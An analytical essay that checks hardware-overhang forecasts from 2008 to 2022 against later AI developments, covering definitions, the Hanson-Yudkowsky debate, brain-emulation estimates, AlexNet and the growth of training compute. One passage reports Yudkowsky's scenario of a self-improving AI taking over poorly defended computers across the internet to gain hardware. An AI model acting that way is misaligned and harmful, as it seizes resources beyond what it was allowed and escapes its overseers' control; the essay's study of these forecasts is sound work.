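# Hardware-overhang arguments from 2008 to 2022, checked against what later happened

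## What a hardware overhang is and how a past claim can be checked

A hardware overhang is existing computing power that artificial intelligence (AI) could use as soon as the missing software, money or permission arrives. Between 2008 and 2022, writers on AI used the idea to predict sudden jumps in what machines can do, enormous numbers of AI copies, and harm from attempts to slow the technology down. By December 2026, enough has happened to check many of those predictions.

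A simple example is the RTX 3090, a graphics card for video games with 24 gigabytes of memory. NVIDIA announced it in *GeForce RTX 3090, A "BFGPU" For Creators, Researchers and Extreme Gamers* (2020), and it went on sale that September. Almost six years later, on 14 August 2026, Alibaba's AI team, Qwen, released Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Uncompressed, the parameters take up about 54 gigabytes, more than twice what the card can hold. Within a week, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face had published compressed copies. The recommended one takes up 15.4 gibibytes, and bowmanslayer measured its speed on a single RTX 3090 at about 41 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second in *Qwen3.8 27B GGUF*.

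The program is capable. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of work on real software projects, Qwen reports a score of 61.7 for the uncompressed model, against 53.4 for Anthropic's much better-known Opus 4.6 Max. The margin is approximate because Qwen used Anthropic's figure for Opus but ran its own models on a corrected version of the test. Opus scores higher on several other tests in the same table, and compression reduces the model's quality somewhat.

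So the card could have run this program on the day it went on sale, had the program existed. Only a file was missing, but making it took far more computing power than one card has, and training methods that nobody had in 2020. There was therefore an overhang for running the model but not for creating it. Such cases are common. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found that one top gaming card can run models that match the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. It adds that developers more often tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the true lag may be somewhat longer.

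### Compute, better methods and effective compute

Compute means the amount of calculation that a task uses or that a set of chips can supply. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. Developers use training compute once, to create a model, and inference compute every time the finished model runs. As a rule of thumb, a model like Qwen3.8-27B uses two FLOP per parameter for each token it produces, or about 54 billion FLOP per token. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token of training text. With ten trillion tokens of text, a round number for illustration, training a model of that size would take about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. With the same compute, the finished model could produce about thirty trillion tokens.

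Algorithmic progress is the reduction, through better methods, in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, estimated its speed by placing about 200 models and 40 benchmarks on one capability scale and separating the gains from more training compute from those due to better software. They estimate that the training compute needed to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an older estimate of about threefold a year, and puts the improvement in FLOP per dollar of hardware at only 1.3 times a year.

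Over five years, a threefold annual gain from better software compounds to a factor of 243 and a sixfold gain to 7,776, while cheaper hardware contributes a factor of less than four. Any claim about what better software could do with existing chips is subject to this uncertainty.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If a lab doubles its chips in a year while methods improve sixfold, its effective compute grows twelvefold. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, tracks this quantity over time and divides it between training and inference. In that model, a software improvement raises the effective compute of every chip at once, whereas a new chip adds only its own capacity. Many overhang arguments depend on this property, because a discovery could in principle raise the effective compute of all installed chips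 within weeks, and chip factories cannot expand the stock that fast.

### Five uses of one term

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, gave the standard definition of the term in its simplest sense. *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines it as a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. Once one such system exists, a large number of them probably do, and this might amplify the impact of human-level AI. The page also describes the alternative, in which the software comes first, while the hardware to run it is still costly, and the first powerful system is very expensive and stays rare. The price and number of the first systems, which anyone can look up afterwards, distinguish the two cases.

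Other writers loosened this definition. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes an overhang as an abundance of cheap and powerful hardware for running AI. The concern is that cheap hardware might let small or low-budget teams build the first superintelligence.

In a second use of the term, the chips are on the market and rich companies could buy them, but nobody with the money believes a far larger training run would be worth it. Andy Jones had this situation in mind when he defined an overhang in 2020. In *Cruxes for overhang*, a September 2023 post for AI Impacts, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman proposed measuring this general kind of overhang by counting the orders of magnitude (factors of ten) by which leading labs could quickly increase training compute if they wanted to and had permission. A lab that trains with 10^25 FLOP and could move to 10^27 within months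 has an overhang of two orders of magnitude.

A third use of the term refers to better algorithms that have yet to be found. LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of this debate, has a reference page on "computing overhang", its term for when new algorithms get far more out of existing computers than the old ones did. Its main example comes from a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became 43 million times faster at solving a benchmark production-planning problem. Hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and algorithms for a factor of 43,000.

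The example is weaker evidence than the page suggests, because steady doubling every year would also produce a gain of roughly 43,000 times over fifteen years. The total therefore cannot show whether the gain came suddenly. The same page applies the idea to whole brain emulation, a proposed way to build AI by scanning a brain and simulating it on a computer. The argument is that the brain did not evolve to run on chips, so other algorithms could probably reach the same abilities with less compute. That is plausible, but the argument includes no estimate of how much less compute they would need or when they might be found.

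The fourth use, copies waiting to be run, follows from the gap between training and inference. Under *Cruxes for overhang* a reader guessed that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 10,000 graphics processors to train and needs about 8 to run. The simplest formula for the number of copies is:

copies = available compute ÷ compute per copy

With the reader's guesses, the training cluster could run 10,000 ÷ 8 = 1,250 copies as soon as training ends. The reader added that a model three times larger takes about nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run. If training takes the same time as before, the cluster grows to 90,000 processors, each copy needs 24, and the number of copies rises to 3,750. On these assumptions, the number of copies the cluster could run grows with every larger model. The formula measures only capacity. It overstates the number of copies by counting the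 whole cluster as available for inference, and understates it by giving each copy its own chips, since one group of chips normally serves many conversations at once.

The fifth use is progress held back by a restriction, and OpenAI used it in 2023 to argue for moving early. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a hypothetical worldwide ban that stops all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then ends completely. Chips keep improving during the ban, so developers can train with far more compute once it ends. A period of extremely rapid growth follows, or perhaps a discontinuity, meaning a single step that delivers several years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. Unusually fast progress that returns a technology to its earlier trend after a restriction is called catch-up growth.

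The speed of catch-up depends on assumptions that the word "overhang" doesn't convey. An economic model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) makes some of them explicit. In its main scenario, a lab's compute quadruples each year, and quadrupling the compute used for research doubles the speed of research. A lab that starts a year late can then follow its original path by devoting one eighth of its compute to research instead of one half. If it devotes the usual half, its research starts at twice the speed it would have had a year earlier. The lab gains ground quickly, but it doesn't immediately reach the point where it would have been without the delay. The catch-up speed would differ if research speed rose more or less steeply with compute, and nobody has measured that relationship for a lab coming out of a ban.

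A hardware overhang is different from a "product overhang", in which the idle resource is finished models and no chips need be idle. Tom Reed reports the product-overhang argument that society could spend years learning to use existing models even if new training stopped, because adoption lags so far behind.

### The dispute over the word

"Hardware overhang" has so many meanings that two people can agree an overhang exists and expect quite different things to happen. In *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023), Stein-Perlman argued that people should avoid the term, or at least define it whenever they use it. When he asked friends what it meant, he got several answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists, which he called "not a useful concept".

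His reason, given in the discussion below the post, was that with arbitrarily good methods, very little hardware would be enough to train human-level AI, so a statement about hardware is meaningless unless it specifies how good the methods are. Decisions also depend on how much hardware a lab uses and how much it could use, and the world's total supply doesn't determine either. One reader replied that the idea makes sense as the probability that a few easy insights would let someone build human-level AI with far less compute than the largest training runs so far. This makes the concept meaningful, but the forecast then depends on the chance of a discovery, which counting chips does not help to estimate.

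Another reader listed seven things they used the word for, including breakthroughs by groups far from the largest computers and the gap between the compute needed to build a system and the compute needed to run it. Stein-Perlman preferred to define it as a situation in which the largest training runs could quickly grow. One objection was that this definition has little to do with how fast progress would be once human-level AI existed, which was the question the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in his book *Superintelligence*, where several readers had first met the term.

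There is a good case for dropping the word "overhang" in new writing, but old claims already contain it, and their arguments depend on it. For these claims, we can still follow the second half of the advice and say each time what is idle and what is missing. The five uses then lead to five different expectations.

| What lies idle | Missing piece | What should follow when it arrives |
|---|---|---|
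| Chips that could run a powerful system | The software | The first such system is cheap to run, and many exist almost at once |
| Money and chips for larger training runs | Belief that the runs will pay | Training compute grows much faster than its earlier trend |
| Unused potential in existing chips | A better method | Capability rises sharply on the same hardware |
| The cluster that trained a model | The finished model | The owner can run very many copies soon after training |
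| Compute that built up during a restriction | An end to the restriction | Catch-up growth, perhaps with a discontinuity |

### How to check a past claim

Checking a past claim starts with establishing who made it, when, and in what words. The date matters because a statement about computers of the 2020s was harder to get right in 2008 than in 2022. The wording matters because later retellings tend to turn "there may be an overhang" into "there will be a jump", which is a different claim.

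The next step is to identify the claim's condition, its "if" part. According to *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the limit ends suddenly or developers evade it, and only if progress can then largely catch up with where it would have been. If no such limit comes into force, the forecast is untested, and years of steady progress without a limit are little evidence of what would happen after one.

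If the condition did come true, checking the claim requires an observable consequence, and the result can depend on which measure is used. In the opening example, Epoch AI's data show a 27-billion-parameter model from June 2024 scoring 36 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. A slightly larger model from March 2025 scored 59 percent, and another from July 2025 scored 74. Qwen reports 87.8 for its 27-billion-parameter model of April 2026 and 89.2 for the August version. By this measure, software filled the idle capacity of small computers step by step over two years. On DeepSWE, a coding test, however, the score tripled between the same two Qwen models, from 13.3 to 42.2, in under four months.

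A tripled score on one test is weaker evidence of a jump in capability because steady progress can also produce a sudden rise. Ho and colleagues model each benchmark as an S-curve, in which scores barely move while the test is too hard, climb quickly when difficulty and ability match, and flatten near the top. Their scale, which combines benchmarks, partly avoids this problem. Frontier models, the most capable at a given date, improved by about 0.6 units a year on this scale, so a discontinuity worth three years of progress would be a single step of about 1.8 units. The scale is still affected by faults in the underlying benchmarks, including the inclusion of models that developers have tuned to the tests.

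The last part of the check is to compare the claim with the obvious alternative, trend extrapolation, which extends the earlier rate of change into the future. Ho and colleagues call such a projection of their own scale a naive forecast. Suppose someone predicts that training runs will grow a hundredfold. Gan cites an estimate that training compute has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years without any overhang. Even if the prediction comes true, it supports the overhang concept only if it named a shorter period or explained in advance why the trend would hold when others expected it to break.

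Many verdicts reached this way are weaker because the original claims are vague about timing. "As soon as the software is developed" gives an order of events but no year. The software could take any length of time to develop, so a critic who declares such a claim wrong after ten years may only be early. Vague definitions cause similar trouble. Readers can disagree about whether "human-level AI" or "powerful AI" has arrived, and therefore about whether a claim has been tested. It is better to leave such a claim open than to choose a definition because it gives a clear result.

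The sample is also small and hand-picked. The forecasts from 2008 to 2022 that people still quote are mostly bold ones, many of the writers had read each other's work, and nobody kept a register of overhang claims at the time. A hit rate from this sample would be weak evidence of how reliable the reasoning is in general. An individual claim can still be shown wrong if it named a condition that came true and a result that others could look for.

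## Claims from 2008 to 2014 that the computers would be ready before the software

The earliest overhang claims described the world's computers as a resource that would sit idle until someone wrote a program that could think. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a well-known claim of this kind in December 2008, during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange. Yudkowsky was a co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He and Hanson disagreed about whether an AI could improve itself so fast that one small project would overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, partly because of spare hardware.

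### Fast chips and slow neurons

Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving itself so slowly that the changes it has already planned will take another fifty years. The AI then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents a bigger cluster, and ends up with perhaps 10,000 times as much hardware. Yudkowsky allowed that the extra hardware might make self-improvement only ten times faster. Even then, the fifty years would shrink to five, and each later improvement would run on all the new machines at once. He noted that human brains grew about fivefold over five million years of evolution, while a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

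He then described a "subtler" overhang in the speed of single steps. A processor of 2008 ran at about two billion cycles per second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times per second. A brain that has to react within a second therefore has time for only about a hundred steps in a row, and it compensates by doing many things in parallel. Yudkowsky suspected that most of this parallel activity amounts to looking up stored answers, which a faster machine could do without. A well-designed program on a midsize cluster might then think much faster than a person, even if the cluster did less total calculation than a brain. He concluded that "our computing hardware has run so far ahead of AI theory" that getting AI right could cause "a huge, discontinuous jolt".

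Yudkowsky gave no date for the forecast, said only that it "could" happen, and added that he did not believe mathematics could predict the course of such an event. His premise about the hardware of 2008 is easier to check. Roadrunner, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, was the fastest computer in the world that year. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives its speed as 1.7 × 10^15 FLOP per second. That is enough raw speed to run the 27-billion-parameter language model from the opening example at about 31,000 tokens per second. But training the same model on ten trillion tokens of text would have taken Roadrunner thirty years at full speed.

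Yudkowsky was right that the computers of 2008 could have run far better software than anyone had, but they could not have produced it by the methods that later worked. He had in mind a program that people would design from an understanding of intelligence, which would not need such a large training run. Nobody has written one, so his claim about what would happen if somebody did has not been tested.

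The point about serial speed has held up less well. One reader objected at the time that the brain's parallel activity is real computation, more like the work of a graphics card than a series of lookups. Graphics cards later made neural networks practical, and they are fast because they do hundreds or thousands of calculations at once. The compressed model in the opening example writes about 41 tokens per second on one such card, while a person speaks at roughly three. Each token takes tens of billions of operations, so a twenty-million-fold advantage in the speed of single steps yields only about a dozen times a person's output. Specialised machines run language models much faster, but nowhere near twenty million times the human pace.

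### Early and smooth, or late and sharp

Two years later Carl Shulman, also of the Singularity Institute, and Anders Sandberg, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, developed the idea into a full argument in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010). By "singularity" they meant an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems, and these design better ones still. The paper begins with a forecast that the roboticist Hans Moravec and others had made from hardware trends. They predicted that cheap computers would exceed the processing power of the human brain within several decades, and that software of human ability would probably follow within two more, which puts human-level AI before 2060.

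Critics usually attacked the second step, since someone can own a fast computer without knowing how to program it. Sandberg (2010) took this objection seriously. In *Why early singularities are softer*, the summary he posted after their talk, he reported that the link between better hardware and better AI was weak in many fields, though real in chess, text processing and computer vision. Hardware had improved about a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. He suggested that AI might depend on rare insights that have to come one after another, in which case 10,000 people working for one year would probably not beat 1,000 people working for ten.

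The argument then depends on whether the hardware or the software is ready last. If the software is fairly easy, researchers will build the first human-level AI as soon as anyone can afford a big enough machine, on the future equivalent of a national supercomputer or Google's servers. Hardly any hardware will be left to run more copies, so the intelligence explosion can go no faster than the supply of new chips allows.

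If the software is hard, chips will pass the level of the human brain and keep getting cheaper while researchers struggle. When the last insight arrives, the hardware will be much better than it needs to be, and the owner will immediately be able to run many copies, or a faster or larger version. Sandberg called this surplus a hardware overhang. Optimists about software should therefore expect an early and fairly smooth change, and pessimists a late and very sharp one. He found it hard to see how anyone could coherently expect a change that was both late and smooth.

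The size of the surplus depends on how late the software is and how fast chips improve in the meantime. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that processing power per dollar grows tenfold every 3.7 years based on supercomputer prices, and every 6.4 years based on ordinary computer prices. If the software comes twenty years after the hardware becomes affordable, the same money buys about 250,000 times as much computing power at the first rate and 1,300 times as much at the second. At the rate reported in more recent work, a factor of 1.3 per year, it buys only about 190 times as much. That is still a large surplus, but slower chip progress makes late software much less dangerous than it seemed in 2010.

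One weaker point in the argument is that Shulman and Sandberg treat the software as missing until the day it is finished. If it arrives in stages, each useful enough that people use more computing power on it, they use up the surplus along the way. A late but smooth change is then quite possible.

The other weak point is the assumption that a project with barely enough hardware to create an AI will have barely enough to run it. This is reasonable for a hand-written program or a copy of a brain, but not for a language model. A developer can need all its hardware to train the model, then have enough to run thousands of copies once training ends.

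### The test case of brain emulation

Whole brain emulation suits the overhang argument particularly well because researchers can estimate the computing power it needs without knowing how the brain produces thought. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for the technology is based on a 2007 workshop in Oxford. Emulation needs a method of scanning a brain in fine detail, enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model, and a computer to run the model. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated when the computer would cost a million dollars, for models at different levels of detail.

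| What the model simulates | FLOP per second | Year, from ordinary computer prices | Year, from supercomputer prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2023 | 2008 |
| Single neurons that fire | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrical activity within neurons | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 |

A project with a billion dollars could have the same machine 19 years earlier by the first estimate and 11 years earlier by the second.

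Graphics cards give a rough check on these dates. In September 2020, a million dollars would have bought about 670 of the RTX 3090 cards from the opening example at their launch price of $1,499, not counting the cost of the computers around them. Their combined peak speed is about 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP per second. That is more than enough for an emulation that models groups of neurons, which was forecast for 2023. It is only about a fortieth of what modelling single neurons requires, so the optimistic date of 2019 for that was wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom note that people were already debating whether consumer graphics chips should count, and that emulations might become several orders of magnitude cheaper if they could run on them.

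The roadmap also says that extra funding can quickly expand scanning facilities or computer power but does much less to fill gaps in the understanding of neurons. The overhang argument therefore applies to money as well as chips, because a project funded after scientists have solved the basic problems can spend all the money on scaling up small demonstrations that already work.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated how likely hardware, neuroscience and scanning each were to be the last piece ready. He ran 100,000 scenarios with randomly drawn values for the level of detail required, the project's budget, future chip prices and the time that scanning and neuroscience would take. Hardware came last in 56 percent of the scenarios, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. Sandberg then calculated how many emulations a million dollars would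 run when the technology first worked. The number is at most one when hardware comes last, because the project has waited until it could just afford the machine, but it can be far larger otherwise, reaching billions in some scenarios.

These results depend heavily on the inputs, as Sandberg says. With an older set of data on computer prices, the most likely bottleneck changes to neuroscience, which comes last in 51 percent of scenarios, while hardware comes last in only 32 percent.

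The simulation also casts doubt on the rule that later transitions are sharper. In Sandberg's scenarios, emulation tends to arrive earlier when neuroscience or scanning is the last requirement met than when hardware is. This is partly because he assumes serious research on scanning begins within thirty years, and partly because the wait for hardware can be very long if emulation needs a great deal of computing power. For a given computing requirement, later software still means a larger hardware surplus. But nobody knows the requirement, and once that uncertainty is included, early arrival is no reason to expect a gentle transition.

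### How later authors put the claim

Between 2011 and 2014 the claim appeared in several texts, mostly by people who knew one another. Anna Salamon and Nick Bostrom wrote in a 2011 abstract, *The Intelligence Explosion*, that most AI researchers then suspected software was the bottleneck. If so, they argued, there might be enough hardware to run AIs much faster than human speed by the time someone designed them. Since anyone can copy software, the number of digital minds could also grow until they filled the available machines. In 2012 Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, developed the abstract into a book chapter that kept the points about speed and copying.

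Muehlhauser and Nick Bostrom use the term "computing overhang" in their article *Why we need friendly AI* (2014). They consider a scenario in which chips keep improving on the old trend while the algorithms for general intelligence prove "fiendishly difficult". AIs could then quickly outnumber people and might think thousands or millions of times faster. Muehlhauser and Bostrom reason carefully from this assumption but don't estimate how likely it is.

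Bostrom gave the idea its most influential form in his book *Superintelligence*, also from 2014. He describes the speed of an AI's improvement as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. A hardware overhang lowers recalcitrance, since the quickest way to improve a human-level program is to run it on computers that already exist. Bostrom also describes a "content overhang", a store of human writing that a new mind could use as soon as it could read. *Superintelligence review* lists the advantages Bostrom saw in AIs over biological minds, including that AIs are easy to copy and edit and that their owners can easily add memory and processing power.

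*Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of the same book's early chapters, records its claim that the amount of warning before human brain emulation depends on which prerequisite arrives last. Sandberg's simulation helps to explain why. If computing power arrives last, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals, and everyone can watch them progress towards the human brain. If neuroscience arrives last, a breakthrough can come after a long period of little apparent progress.

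A participant in another session of the group, *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, thought the case for a fast takeoff was weak because both overhangs had probably been used up already, and each could happen only once anyway. This was badly wrong about hardware in 2014, when the large expansion in the use of chips for AI had barely started. It looks much better as a guess about the situation when human-level AI is near. Developers have trained language models on a large part of the internet's text, so the models could draw on it before reaching human ability.

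### Two slower forecasts from 2008

Hanson and the economist James Miller had both offered different pictures of brain emulations, which they called "bots", in the same exchange of posts in November 2008. In Miller's scenario, somebody builds the first bot as early as possible, for prestige, even at a large loss. A group with $300 million would rent off-peak time on much larger machines instead of buying a computer, and could use hardware worth roughly $3 billion for a thousand hours. The first bot might still need ten seconds to do as much thinking as a person does in one.

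So the first bot in Miller's scenario is extremely expensive, slow, and the only one. It matters because everyone knows that computers get cheaper, so people will expect cheap bots years before any exist, and that expectation will change the world. Miller predicted that governments would then spend trillions on crash programmes, and that the United States and China might both neglect safety for fear of losing the race.

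Hanson expected investors to enter once a project with a one percent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Dozens of groups would try, most would fail within a decade, and the first success would attract much more investment. He doubted that the leader could be much more than a year ahead. The leading groups would cut the cost of running an emulation by several orders of magnitude, easily at first and then with increasing difficulty, mostly through many small improvements. They would start to sell emulations when these became cheaper than human workers, and after some months or years of regulation and adjustment the economy would settle into a faster rate of growth. Shulman replied that the first group with cheap emulations would do better to have copies of its own engineers improve them.

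Nobody has emulated a human brain, so neither forecast has been tested directly. But both were also meant to describe how an expensive new kind of mind would enter an economy, so they can be compared with the language models of the 2020s. Miller was right that expectations would run ahead of the technology and attract a very large amount of money, although private companies have supplied most of it. He was wrong that the first machine would be slow, because language models could write faster than people from the beginning. Hanson's estimate of the leader's advantage has held up well. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and a year later Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus matched or beat it on many standard tests.

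Miller's and Hanson's forecasts did not depend on idle hardware, and together they matched more of what happened in the 2020s than the prediction of a sudden jolt did. Miller had to assume only that people would build the first system as soon as they could afford it. Hanson reasoned from how earlier technologies had spread.

### Idle chips after 2012

The first good evidence of an overhang in practice came from a competition in 2012. Entrants wrote programs to sort photographs into a thousand categories, using 1.2 million labelled examples from the ImageNet collection. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won with a neural network now known as AlexNet. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3 percent of the test pictures, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. The winning entry averaged the answers of several networks,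 but that explains only a small part of the gap, since one network alone had an error rate of about 18 percent.

Krizhevsky and his colleagues trained the network in five or six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, which NVIDIA had sold to video-game players since November 2010 for about $500 each. Together the cards had a peak speed of about 3.2 × 10^12 FLOP per second, roughly one five-hundredth of Roadrunner's speed in 2008. The basic method, a convolutional neural network trained by backpropagation, dated from the 1980s. Far more computing power existed than anyone was using for this purpose. Researchers had lacked a large set of labelled pictures, some improvements in technique, and a program that made good use of graphics cards.

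This looks like a small version of Yudkowsky's jolt. Software improved, old hardware suddenly became much more useful, and results on a well-known test improved more than in previous years. But the next step did not follow at once. The AlexNet paper says that the graphics cards' memory and the time the researchers were willing to wait had limited the network's size, and that faster cards and more data should give better results. Millions of other graphics cards existed, but the researchers had no practical way to train one network on thousands of them.

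In *AI and Compute*, an analysis OpenAI published in May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the compute used in the largest training runs since AlexNet. It had doubled every 3.4 months and had grown more than 300,000-fold by the time of AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained to play the board game Go in 2017. If it had doubled every two years, in line with Moore's law, it would have grown about sevenfold. The remaining factor of more than 40,000 came from using more chips, running them for longer, and choosing chips better suited to the work.

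An increase of that size in five years was possible only because a very large amount of the computing power available to AI had gone unused. The writers of 2008 to 2014 were right about that, but they expected one missing piece to make all of it usable. Amodei and Hernandez describe a series of obstacles. Until 2014 few groups had the equipment to train on many graphics cards, and most results used between one and eight. For the next two years the largest projects used 10 to 100, and adding more brought diminishing returns because of how researchers divided the work. New methods, chips designed for neural networks, and faster connections between chips later raised this limit.

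Each solution put some of the idle capacity to use and made the next obstacle worth working on. Developers also had to convince somebody to pay for larger runs, and their best argument was good results from the previous size. The compute behind the largest runs therefore grew extremely fast, doubling eighteen times in five years, but did not rise to the limit in one step. People in the field could follow the growth as it happened.

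### Building at the edge of supply in the 2020s

By 2020 the largest projects could no longer rely on computers that happened to be available. In May of that year, the month OpenAI presented GPT-3, Microsoft announced a machine with 10,000 graphics processors that it had built specifically for OpenAI. Microsoft ranked it among the five most powerful publicly known supercomputers in the world. For its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, Meta used more than 16,000 NVIDIA H100 processors in a cluster it had built for AI. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend up to $500 billion on new data centres over four years. The next month Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company was staggering the release of GPT-4.5 because it was out of graphics processors.

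The developers knew roughly what they wanted to train, and then ordered, built or waited for the hardware, so the computers don't seem to have been ready before the software. Sandberg describes the hardware-limited case as a project close to the limit of what researchers can afford, which fits these developers well.

The limit was not absolute, however, because Meta's largest training run used less than a twentieth of the 350,000 H100 processors it planned to own by the end of 2024. The rest had other uses, such as choosing what to show people on Facebook and Instagram, running finished models and testing new ideas. A company that put one training run ahead of everything else could have made it larger, but only by giving up profitable uses of its chips and connecting machines in different places. This spare capacity was therefore much smaller and more expensive to use than what AlexNet's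 successors drew on. Better methods can also get more out of chips that are already fully used, so a shortage of processors does not rule out an overhang in software.

### Which branch came true

The first branch of the 2010 argument has been much more accurate about how leading systems are created. The software did not appear all at once, decades after the hardware. Developers reached each new level of ability when they could assemble the necessary computing power, and the growth of its supply has limited them since.

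The early branch was also wrong about the number of copies. Sandberg expected a project at the limit of its hardware to have little left to run more of them, but the machines that train a language model can run a great many. Language models therefore combined the shortage of hardware expected in the early branch with the abundance of copies expected in the late one. Shulman and Sandberg did not allow for this combination, which arises from the weak point in their reasoning about how much computing power it takes to create an AI and how much it takes to run one.

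It is also unclear whether AI came "early", which in this argument means before computers match the brain's computing power. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, Roadrunner passed it in 2008, and the language models of the 2020s came more than a decade late. If the figure is 10^18, large training clusters passed it a few years ago, and Meta's had a peak of about 1.6 × 10^19. If it is 10^22, no such cluster has come near it. Under the 2010 argument, the lowest figure implies a sharp break and the highest a smooth transition. If present systems do not count as human-level AI, a late and sharp arrival is still possible.

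Even if the early and smooth branch was right, it would be generous to credit the concept of overhang. The branch is the case without an overhang, and it amounts to little more than the claim that people build expensive things when they can first afford them. Miller assumed as much in 2008 without using the concept. Moravec and the others whom Shulman and Sandberg criticised had also expected AI to arrive when the hardware did. Anyone who extended the trend in computing power and ignored any surplus would have reached a similar forecast.

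Shulman and Sandberg linked the two branches by adding that the later the software came relative to the hardware, the sharper the change would be. This rules out some combinations of delay and sharpness, but a single history can hardly test it, because a test would need several cases with different delays. The nearest thing to a second case is the period after 2012, when software arrived after a long accumulation of unused chips. If the link held, the change should have been sharp. Performance jumped on one image test, and compute then grew rapidly but continuously for five years.

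The writers' own expectations also count against them. Yudkowsky stated flatly that hardware had run ahead, Sandberg leaned towards a software bottleneck, and Salamon and Bostrom reported that most researchers did too. If Shulman and Sandberg had given the first branch a high probability in 2010, its success would count in their favour. They made a conditional argument with an outcome for each branch, and the overhang branch drew most of the attention.

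## The 2020 claim that training runs could grow a hundredfold within months

In 2020 even the largest AI projects cost very little compared with what some companies could afford. Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher, argued in July of that year that this was an overhang. Two months earlier OpenAI had described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Jones expected it to trigger projects a hundred times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies, "with timelines measured in months". Few overhang claims include both a number and a time frame, so this one is unusually easy to check.

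Jones defined an overhang as a situation in which people have been able to build transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did) for quite some time, but haven't because nobody has realised they could. When somebody does realise, the AI they build is much more capable than everyone expected.

### From $5 million to $1 billion

Jones took an estimate of about $5 million for GPT-3's computing and guessed that staff had cost another $10 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital investment, which he rounded to $100 billion for all three. A $1 billion project would take one percent of that. Waymo, the self-driving car company, was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology that Jones thought was much further from market. He considered GPT-3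 the first AI system with obvious and immediate economic value, so he thought the only remaining obstacle was that executives regarded language models as pure research.

Jones also thought that computing could become much cheaper. He measured it in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations per second for one day, and GPT-3 took about 3,640 of them. The $5 million estimate assumed NVIDIA's V100 processors, which cost $10,000 each and performed 30 trillion operations per second. Spreading that price over a year gives about $1,000 per petaFLOPS-day. By his figures, a $1,000 gaming card could reach 125 trillion operations per second on its circuits for neural networks, which lowers the price to $25. He called this a useful lower bound, but suspected that other bottlenecks kept anyone from reaching it, since otherwise GPT-3 would have appeared much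 sooner.

A billion dollars buys about 275 times the compute of GPT-3 at $1,000 per petaFLOPS-day and about 11,000 times at $25, so the price determines whether that sum covers a thousandfold increase. Jones concluded that existing technology budgets could plausibly support an increase of 100 to 1,000 times in the very near term. He priced the thousandfold model at $1 billion, but he equated it with a million petaFLOPS-days, which is only 275 times GPT-3. At his higher price, a true thousandfold run would have cost $3.6 billion. A billion dollars would still have covered a hundredfold run at either price.

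### Why Google and DeepMind had not done it already

Google had invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-3, and had more computers than OpenAI. A reader of the post asked what had stopped Google from training such a model in private. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that Google's researchers did not believe it would work. Gwern made the same case in the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), which contrasted the beliefs of three organisations.

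OpenAI's leading researchers held that simple neural networks become more intelligent when developers train larger ones on more data. By Gwern's account, Google Brain, one of Google's two AI groups, was too practical for such expensive speculation and built large models mainly when it expected to use them in products like Google Translate. DeepMind, the other group, thought that general AI required something like a brain, which researchers would have to work out module by module. It would spend heavily on scaling a method that had already solved a hard problem, as it had with the game-playing system AlphaZero, but saw no need to stake the company on one idea. OpenAI had less money and fewer staff than these rivals, so betting on scale was its best chance against them.

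Gwern acknowledged judging these organisations from outside, but one number in *The Scaling Hypothesis* supports the account. OpenAI estimated that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 petaFLOPS-days in 2017, about half as much as GPT-3. DeepMind could evidently carry out a run of that size three years before GPT-3, so a shortage of chips is a poor explanation for its absence from language modelling.

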